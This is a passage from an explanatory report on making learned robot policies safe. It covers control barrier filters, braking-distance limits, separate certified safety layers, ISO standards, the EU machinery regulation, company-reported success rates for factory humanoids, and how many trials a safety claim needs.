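where u is the command, f(x) is the change that would happen without a command, and g(x) describes the command's effect. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

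∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −αh(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It reads the policy's command and the present state.
2. If the command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the filter finds the closest command that does and sends that one.

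For a gripper that can change its speed instantly, h can simply be its distance from a wall. The condition then limits the gripper's approach speed to αh. If α is 2 per second, the limit is 1 m/s at half a metre and 0.2 m/s at 10 cm.

If the robot starts in the safe region, the model is exact, and an allowed command always exists, h never becomes negative. This holds in every attempt, however bad the policy is, whereas constrained RL only limits an average. A suitable h is hard to find, and the filter protects only against the danger that h describes.

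### Stopping in time

A real robot needs time to brake. Suppose it moves at v metres a second towards an obstacle D metres away, starts to brake 0.1 seconds after the command, and slows down at 2 m/s². It travels 0.1v during the delay and v²/4 while braking, so the distance left over is

h = D − 0.1v − v²/4

With half a metre of free distance, h reaches zero at 1.23 m/s, so the robot must stay below about 1.2 m/s. At 1 m/s it would stop with 15 cm to spare, but at 1.5 m/s it would need 71 cm. The limit depends heavily on the assumptions:

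| Change to the example | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.23 m/s |
| Delay of 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s | 0.94 m/s |
| Braking at 1 m/s², perhaps because of a heavy load | 0.90 m/s |
| Person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 0.37 m/s |

An error in the measured distance can void the guarantee. Suppose the obstacle is 40 cm away but the camera system reports 50 cm. The filter allows 1.23 m/s, which satisfies the condition at 50 cm but not at 40 cm. The robot begins to brake exactly when the calculation requires and still hits the obstacle at about 0.63 m/s, half its original speed.

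A developer who knows that the error never exceeds 10 cm can subtract 10 cm from every measured distance, which lowers the speed limit to 1.08 m/s. It is hard to establish a maximum error for a learned vision network. If the network misses a glass door altogether, the filter does nothing to avoid it.

### Safe practice on real arms

Padalkar avoided much of this measurement problem by fixing the target in place. In one experiment, an arm learned to pour two ping-pong balls, used instead of liquid, from a flask into a mug at a known position. A hand-written template limited the arm's movement. The flask couldn't tilt on its way to the mug, and it had to stay above the table. Close to the mug, its tilt depended on the remaining distance, and it couldn't move sideways while pouring. RL chose the movements within these limits.

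The real arm reached a 100% success rate after an average of 65 attempts, which took 16 minutes excluding resets. Padalkar repeated the training five times and reports no spills or collisions. With no collisions in about 325 attempts, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1.1%.

Simulated arms did much worse without the template. With one learning algorithm, the arm collided in 12% of attempts in the median training session when the reward mainly judged the outcome, and in 20% when it also rewarded progress. With a second algorithm, the arm had fewer collisions, but mainly because it often learned not to move at all. Padalkar did not train the real arm without the template because that many collisions would have caused too much wear.

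A limit on position doesn't necessarily limit force. In another task, the arm pressed a clamp with five pegs into holes in a table. The program kept the clamp within a box 8 mm wide and 8 mm deep, and one version of the reward subtracted a penalty for contact force. The arm learned the task in about 70 attempts with or without the penalty, but the penalty made it press far less hard. Without the penalty, the arm kept experimenting after reaching 100% success, pushed too hard and started to fail again.

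The experiment measured the average squared force over each attempt, which can hide a sharp blow. In an attempt of 100 steps, a steady force of 10 newtons gives the same average as 100 newtons in a single step and no force in the rest, but the single blow would do much more harm to a finger in the way.

Making the arm move smoothly can also make it worse at limiting contact forces. On the BNC connector task, Padalkar compared ordinary random exploration with a version in which each new movement continued smoothly from the arm's recent positions. The smooth version reduced jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by orders of magnitude, and took almost the same number of attempts to learn the task. But it reacted more slowly to high contact forces and so reduced them less.

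Filters can also hinder learning. In a simulated test by Padalkar, a robot had to pass through a narrow gap. A filter that moved unsafe positions back into the safe area prevented every collision, but the robot often got stuck at the gap. Exploration guided by the demonstrations worked better because the recorded paths were almost identical at the gap. The robot succeeded from the start without a hand-written rule for the walls.

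### A separate safety layer

Nobody can list everything that a VLA with billions of parameters might do. Engineers therefore usually leave the policy uncertified and put a smaller, conventional system between it and the motors. This system limits speed and force, slows or stops the robot when a person comes too close, and responds to the emergency stop. It is simple enough for an outside body to test and certify. The developer can retrain the policy without changing this system, as long as its limits were set for the worst movement the robot could make, not just the old policy's usual movements.

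Alliancy's *Robots humanoïdes* describes Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by Agility, which has an isolated supervisory computer that can stop it. Near a person, Digit must keep its hands below pelvis height, and the supervisory computer orders a stop if the main controller breaks this rule because of a bug, a breakdown or an attack. Digit also has a stop button on its back, and an operator with an emergency stop still accompanies it between work areas. These details come from Agility's co-founder, Jonathan Hurst.

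The rule about Digit's hands is easy to check, because a computer can calculate their height from the joint angles. Taking an object from a person's hand would be harder to check, since the robot would have to interpret what the person wants. Hurst expects each behaviour of this kind to need statistical evidence from about 10,000 hours of operation. Even 10,000 hours without a dangerous event would be compatible with a rate of one every 2,700 hours. A hundred robots working 22 hours a day would together reach 2,700 hours in little more than a day.

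### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power works for most fixed arms because brakes in the joints can hold them in place, but a humanoid without power falls over. If a robot 1.7 m tall toppled like a rigid rod, its head would be moving at about 7 m/s when it hit the floor.

The European Union's machinery law addresses this kind of problem by requiring an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The stop may trigger protective movements where necessary. A power failure must not cause a hazard, and no moving part or object the machine is holding may fall.

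For a balancing robot, the safest response to danger may be to take another step or sit down. Both require power, working sensors and a balance controller, which may itself be a learned network like SONIC. If it is, the certified layer is no longer separate from the uncertified policy, because the robot can't stop safely unless the learned controller works. A developer could add a simpler, conventional controller just for sitting down, but it would have to work from any posture the learned controller might leave the robot in.

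### What the robot is holding

A layer that checks only speed, force and separation does not account for what the gripper is holding. If it limits contact force to 50 newtons, the pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre when that force is spread over a rubber pad of 10 square centimetres, but about 5,000 when it is applied through 2 cm of a knife edge 0.05 mm thick. A robot carrying hot coffee can scald someone even if its arm moves slowly and never touches them.

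The tilt limits in Padalkar's pouring experiment would prevent some spills, but they are a template for only one kind of task, and Padalkar acknowledges that writing templates for new tasks can be cumbersome. A robot that accepts any instruction would need limits for every kind of object it might pick up, or a learned model that recognises dangerous ones. That model would be part of the safety system, and it could fail in an unfamiliar kitchen just as the policy can.

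### Standards for arms and humanoids

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the third edition of ISO 10218-1, is the international safety standard for industrial robots. It covers risk assessment, robot design, controls, safety functions, and how to verify that they work. Its published scope doesn't set separate rules for learned behaviour, so a robot with a learned policy presumably has to meet the same requirements as a programmed one.

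That scope leaves out household robots and service robots in places open to the public. It also treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so someone still has to assess each application, including its gripper, objects and surroundings. The assessor would consider a sharp or hot object if they knew in advance what the robot would pick up.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant for machines that could become unstable without power, including humanoids and four-legged robots. In mid-2026, it was still a committee draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, so its contents may change. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a European adoption project that began in January 2026.

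The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It doesn't cover inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid. A planned second part will cover particular applications. Like ISO 10218-1, the draft defines its scope by robot type and workplace, and the published scope doesn't distinguish learned balance controllers from conventional ones.

### What European law requires

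The European Union's machinery regulation addresses learning directly. It is due to replace the existing directive on 20 January 2027. In the version consolidated in May 2026, it includes these requirements:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way after sale.
- A control system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
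- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this includes the machine's learning phase.
- Software that performs safety functions must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function. This requirement doesn't seem to apply to a learned policy that only folds towels behind a conventional safety layer. The law therefore gives manufacturers another reason to keep learned policies separate from safety functions. It also requires the emergency stop to be a backup for other protective measures, so manufacturers can't rely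 on a person pressing a button instead of building in limits.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" in its list of terms. A robot that keeps training while it works presumably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a VLA does if its parameters stay fixed after it leaves the factory. The phrase "defined task" is also hard to apply to a model like π0.7, which is supposed to perform tasks nobody listed in advance. A manufacturer might define the task broadly, but the risk assessment would then have to cover everything in that definition.

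The law exempts robots and other machinery specially built for temporary research use in laboratories, where robots are likely to experiment most freely.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how these rules relate to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write the relevant requirements into the machinery regulation, where they will apply from 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, expects that manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

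*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion article in Social Europe, objects that this leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules for two years. The delay may matter less than the article suggests, because the same amendments postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for other regulated products to the same date. The content of the rules the Commission will write is more important. The AI Act regulates the quality of training data, and the article argues that the machinery regulation currently has no equivalent. Such rules matter for a robot that learned from demonstrations, because the choice of recordings can affect safety as much as the choice of motors or brakes.

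## How reliable are learned behaviours in the field?

A manufacturer's risk assessment needs evidence of how a robot performs in real workplaces, with dirty floors, worn parts and people nearby. Companies have begun to publish figures on field performance, mainly from factories and warehouses, but they choose what to report and nearly always do the measuring themselves.

### What companies have published

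One of the longest factory pilots took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02 humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts three at a time onto a welding fixture, with a tolerance of 5 mm. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports 11 months of deployment, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts. BMW Group confirms the 30,000 cars but gives the duration as ten months. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) says two robots took part.

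Figure's targets were to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to have no human interventions during a shift. In its post, the company doesn't say whether the robots met these targets or which parts of the behaviour they had learned. The pilot shows that a humanoid can keep working for months, but it is weak evidence about learned policies.

At three parts per cycle, the total of 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds of running time. BMW's line required an 84-second cycle. The robots may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, working slowly or stopped.

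Xiaomi's figures are more informative about learning, because the company has named the learned parts. In its car factory, a humanoid takes self-tapping nuts from a feeder and places them in a fixture, and the station then tightens them. Xiaomi says that details of the nut, such as its inner splines, make this harder than it sounds (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) describes a VLA called Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and a second model, TacRefineNet, that adjusts the grasp by touch.

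In March 2026, Xiaomi reported that two robots in a factory test achieved a 90.2% success rate over three hours while keeping the line's required pace of one cycle every 76 seconds (TechRepublic, *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*, 2026). Xiaomi said the success rate had risen to 98% by July, one percentage point below that of human workers (TechNode, *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory*, 2026).

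Three hours at that pace is only about 142 cycles. If Xiaomi counted one success or failure per cycle, the exact 95% confidence interval for the March result runs from about 84% to 94.5%. Nobody can calculate an interval for the July result, because the announcement left out the number of parts. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that the announcement also left out the cycle time, uptime and level of autonomy.

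At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel-hub bearings, 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts at 15 workstations. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a commentary by a writer at a market-analysis firm, reports a success rate above 98% over about 1,000 hours and 60,000 parts. The 1,000 hours are probably the total for all 15 robots, an average of about 67 hours each in a year, though the commentary doesn't specify this. If so, each robot loaded about 60 parts an hour, which is plausible at 35 to 40 seconds per part. If each robot had run for 1,000 hours, it would have loaded only four parts an hour.

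Agility's Digit has a much longer record. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, cites more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites. At a warehouse near Atlanta run by the logistics company GXO, Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* puts Digit's accuracy there at about 98% "while on-task", which may exclude time when the robot was out of service or waiting for help. If the company measured accuracy per tote, Digit made about 2,000 errors.

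The behaviour of Agility Robotics' robot Digit is only partly learned. The company's *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) describes a mixture of conventional control, demonstrations, reinforcement learning and simulation, but does not give the contribution of each to moving the totes.

Two of Physical Intelligence's partners rely on a learned policy, the VLA π0.6. In accounts that Physical Intelligence (2026) published, Weave describes folding laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra describes packing customers' orders in warehouses. When the developers added Weave's recordings to the pretraining data, interventions per load fell by 50%, and runs of two or more missed grasps fell by 42%. Ultra's robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. The autonomy figure isn't a success rate, because a robot can need help and still pack every order correctly.

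AgiBot claims the highest success rate, above 99.9%, for its G2 robots, which put tablets into test fixtures at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. The company's release, carried by AAP, also reports a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds and up to 310 units an hour. A robot that handles one tablet per cycle can manage only about 185 an hour, so the hourly figure is probably for more than one robot.

The following two tables put the deployments side by side. Dashes mark missing information.

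| Robot and site | Task | Running time | Success rate | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW | load sheet metal | over 1,250 h | — (target: above 99%) | — (target: none per shift) |
| Xiaomi humanoid, March | load nuts | 3 h | 90.2% | — |
| Xiaomi humanoid, July | load nuts | — | 98% | — |
| Kuavo, ZhaoFeng | load bearing parts | about 1,000 h | above 98% | — |
| Digit, nine sites | mostly move totes | over 65,000 h | about 98%, at GXO only | — |
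| Ultra, warehouses | pack orders | one full shift | chart only | 96.4% autonomy |
| Weave, laundromat | fold laundry | — | — | halved per load |
| AgiBot G2, Longcheer | load tablets | — | above 99.9% | — |

| Robot | Barriers | Learned part | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | extra barriers and partitions | — | the maker |
| Xiaomi humanoid | — | VLA and grasp correction by touch | the maker |
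| Kuavo | — | grasping, at least in part | — |
| Digit | usual before Digit 5 | some skills | the maker |
| Ultra and Weave | — | VLA that controls the arms | the companies using the model |
| AgiBot G2 | — | — | the maker |

There is even less field evidence for household robots. Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes came from a test, not from customers' daily use. Market Business News reports that 1X is taking orders for its home robot NEO, with the first US deliveries planned for 2026. NEO will have basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert for harder tasks. Unless 1X publishes separate figures for chores done by the robot alone and those done by the expert, outsiders won't be able to tell how many NEO completed on its own.

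### What a success rate means for a shift

At one cycle every 76 seconds, an eight-hour shift has about 379 cycles. Suppose each failure takes a person three minutes to sort out:

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Time spent on failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 37 | 111 minutes |
| 98% | 8 | 23 minutes |
| 99% | 4 | 11 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 1 minute |

Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures to deal with. The estimate of eight failures per shift assumes that Xiaomi's robot still kept to the 76-second cycle in July. A slower robot with the same success rate would fail fewer times per shift because it would make fewer attempts.

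Three minutes may be far too long or too short, depending on what goes wrong. If a nut falls on the table and the robot picks up another, the line loses a few seconds. If a crooked nut jams the fixture, everyone further down the line may have to wait. BMW's requirements show why a factory needs to track both kinds of event. A ten-hour shift at 84 seconds per cycle has about 430 cycles, so even a robot that places parts correctly in 99% of cycles misplaces a part in about four. It can meet the target of no interventions only if it can correct those errors itself.

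For a robot with remote help, the operator's time matters more than the number of failures. If Ultra's 96.4% is a share of time, as in Weave's chart, a remote operator controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One operator could then look after 27 robots, but only if no two ever needed help at once. With ten robots that need help independently, when one robot needs help, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the other nine does too.

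Speed also limits how useful a reliable robot is. A skilled worker at ZhaoFeng loads a part in about 15 seconds, less than half the time a Kuavo takes. AgiBot has proposed a measure called Worken that takes this into account. As PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* explains, it is

number of active robots × hours of autonomous work × output relative to a benchmark

If a skilled worker takes 15 seconds to do a task and a robot takes 37.5, the robot's relative output is 15/37.5, or 0.4. Fifteen such robots working for eight hours would provide 48 effective hours, equivalent to six people on the same shift. A company that compared its robots with a slower worker would get a higher score. The formula also doesn't subtract the time people spend rescuing the robots.

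### Why long runs differ from single trials

Laboratory trials can overstate reliability because someone usually puts the objects back in place before each attempt, whereas in the field each cycle starts with the objects where the last one left them. Suppose each cycle pushes a tray 0.2 mm to the right, and the policy fails once the tray is 10 mm out of place. The policy would succeed in 20 out of 20 laboratory trials, but in a continuous run it would start to fail after about 50 cycles and keep failing until someone moved the tray back.

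The robotics company Tommoro Robotics found a similar problem while developing a VLA called Habilis-β. Some models had a high success rate in single trials but got worse quickly when they had to repeat the task. *Habilis-β* (2026) therefore combines throughput with a second measure of a continuous run:

mean time between interventions = T ÷ K

Here T is the length of the run in seconds and K is the number of interventions. That number includes every cycle that exceeds a time limit and, on a real robot, every time an operator stops the run.

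The company also changed the training data. Ordinary demonstrations stop after one success, so they contain few examples of how one cycle leads into the next. The company recorded about 10 hours of people repeating the task without resetting the scene. Before that, the model had learned from "play data", recordings of people using the robot to move objects around with no set task. These include many regrasps and small corrections.

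The company then ran its model and π0.5 for an hour each on a humanoid doing a logistics task:

| Measure | Habilis-β | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks per hour | 124 | 19 |
| Mean time between interventions | 137.4 s | 46.1 s |
| Success rate | 82.7% | 19.6% |

Habilis-β did much better, but it still needed help about 26 times in the hour. That matches its number of failures, since 124 successes at a rate of 82.7% imply 150 attempts. For π0.5, interventions and failures also match, at 78 each. Almost every failure on the real robot therefore seems to have needed a person, and neither model can have recovered on its own very often after missing the time limit. The baselines learned the task from the same 10 hours of recordings, so the continuous recordings alone can't explain the difference between the models.

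The average time between interventions can be misleading without knowing how fast the robot works. In simulation, Habilis-β averaged 39.2 seconds between interventions and π0.5 averaged 30.5, but Habilis-β completed about six tasks per intervention while π0.5 completed about one. The average also doesn't show when the interventions happened. Twenty-six interventions spread over an hour give the same result as 26 in its last ten minutes, though the second pattern would suggest that something was drifting or breaking.

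An hour of operation can reveal a drifting tray but is too short to show joint wear. At BMW, the forearm was the hardware that failed most often on Figure 02. Figure blamed heat, tight packaging and the movements the forearm had to make, and redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. Wear can also cause a policy to fail before anything breaks. If a gripper's pads become smooth, the grip force that worked in the demonstrations may let a part slip.

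A robot's surroundings also change over weeks. According to City News Service, success rates above 95% are feasible in a laboratory, but the ZhaoFeng robots needed more data from the production line to stay above 98% because of oil stains, changing light and people walking past. When the robots first arrived, they couldn't hold the parts steadily, and fixing this took about 15,000 training grasps. A new batch of parts with a different coating could bring some of the problem back. Even a test lasting months would miss this if no such batch arrived during it.

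### How much evidence a claim about harm needs

A dropped part may happen several times a shift, but an injury should be so rare that most tests will contain none. What a record without failures proves depends on its length. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, this probability must be no more than 5% when p is 0.001. That requires

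n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

so about 3,000 trials without a single failure. The number is lower than the 3,700 given earlier for Humanoid's target because a safety claim only has to rule out failure rates that are too high, so a one-sided limit is enough. If one failure occurs, the test needs about 4,700 trials in total.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure | Running time at 76 s per cycle |
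|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 63 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 630 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 63,000 hours |

A factory can establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 cycles in about eight shifts. That is not enough to support a claim about injuries, because a robot that injured someone once in 1,000 cycles would do so about every three shifts. To show a rate below 1 in a million, a single robot would have to run day and night for more than seven years.

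Even Digit's record is short by this standard. If its 65,000 hours included no serious injuries, the true rate could still be as high as one every 21,700 hours, or about one for every 11 years of full-time work. Agility's release doesn't give the number of injuries, so this is the strongest safety claim the hours could support.

The calculation also assumes independent trials, and 3,000 cycles with one robot, one batch of parts and one trained crew are not independent. If one crew in 20 tends to reach into the robot's workspace, no number of cycles with a careful crew will show what happens with one that reaches in. Six hundred cycles at each of five sites would be better evidence than 3,000 at one.

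Barriers make a robot's operating hours harder to interpret as evidence of safety. BMW added barriers and partitions around Figure 02. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interviewee from a humanoid maker describes waist-high barriers that keep people and robots apart. Hours logged behind a barrier reflect the safety of the robot and barrier together, so a robot that would hit anyone within reach could still have a perfect safety record.

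Agility says that Digit 5 will work near people without such barriers. The new robot detects people and can move around them, stop or sit down. It also has new legs and can lift heavier loads. Most of the 65,000 hours come from Digit 4, so they aren't evidence that the new detection system works and are only partial evidence of how reliable the new machine is.

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that its Digit robot passed a field inspection at a customer's site. The inspector was a laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, rather than OSHA itself. Such an inspection checks whether a machine meets certain requirements, so it can reveal a badly designed emergency stop, for example, but it can't measure how often people will get hurt.

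Near misses would provide evidence sooner than injuries because they are more common. Figure's post on the BMW pilot gives the number of parts, cars and steps, but not of near misses. A useful record would include every time the robot came too close to someone, dropped a load or triggered a protective stop, along with the hours it worked near people.

After an accident, investigators would also have to find out whether the learned policy was responsible. If an arm hits someone, the robot's logs may show that:

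- The policy commanded the movement, so the learned behaviour was at fault.
- The policy commanded a different movement, and a motor or sensor failed.
- The safety controller should have blocked the command but didn't detect the person.
- A remote operator was steering.

More than one of these can be true. Remote operation matters for companies like Weave, Ultra and 1X, where a person may take over just as something is going wrong. A video or a medical report may show that a robot caused an injury, but a claim that its AI was to blame remains an allegation until the logs or other evidence support it. The same is true of a company's claim that the operator was to blame.

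### Will the robots improve quickly?

Companies expect fast improvement because robots at work keep producing training data. When one of Ultra's robots gets stuck, a remote operator helps, and the recording is used to train the next model. Ultra reports a significant improvement with each generation from π0 to π0.6 and sees "no signs of slowing down". Xiaomi cut its failure rate at the nut station from 9.8% to 2% in four months.

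Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes a first demonstration of sequencing, a logistics job that Figure considers much more complex than loading sheet metal. This time Figure names the learned part, a model called Helix 02 that controls the whole body. NVIDIA says that Agility expects larger models trained in simulation to adapt Digit to a new task or layout in hours instead of weeks. Neither the demonstration nor the forecast comes with a success rate.

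Repeat customers are better evidence of reliability because they know how often the robots stop and how much help they need. GXO has used Digit since 2024 and plans to deploy it at two more sites from early 2027, according to Agility Robotics (2026). The release also mentions paid programmes with three unnamed manufacturers, but these are at an early stage and could end without a larger order.

Sceptics reply that the successes come from simple jobs in carefully prepared places. *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Centrum.cz article on humanoids in car factories, notes that Figure 02 did one task throughout its pilot at BMW, while the people around it moved between tasks and dealt with exceptions. It also says that car makers publish almost no direct comparisons of cycle times, and that nobody has publicly shown that a humanoid on a production line pays for itself. Renault,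 which runs 11,000 conventional industrial robots, considers human dexterity and quick decisions irreplaceable, but it plans to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 by the end of 2027.

Xiaomi's results leave open how much learning carries over from one task to the next. In July the company reported 90% success on two new tasks, sorting flexible side panels for a car's centre console and folding parts bins, which is almost exactly the rate the nut task had reached in March. If each new task starts at 90% and then takes months of work, automating a factory with hundreds of tasks will take a long time. If the new tasks reached 90% much faster than the nut task did, some of the learning must have carried over, but Xiaomi hasn't said how long they took.

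Sales so far are small. Agility had $1.8 million in revenue and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, according to Crowe, who cites its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Da Costa writes in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* that about 64% of that revenue came from related parties, and that one of Agility's investors reportedly bought five robots that accounted for more than half of it. Agility also has more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, all from one customer by Crowe's account, but they depend on the company meeting contractual milestones. Few outside customers have yet paid for enough robots to test the companies' claims, though low revenue doesn't show that the robots are unreliable.

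Whether a customer saves money depends heavily on how long the robot can work without help. Agility plans to rent out the Digit 5 for about $8,500 a month, plus a deployment fee of $25,000. If the robot works 20 hours a day, every day, as the company says it will be able to, the rent comes to about $14 an hour. If it works a single eight-hour shift on 22 days a month, the rent is about $48 an hour. If it works at half a person's speed, the rent for the work a person does in an hour is double these figures. A night shift only saves money if nobody has to stay in the building to help the robot.
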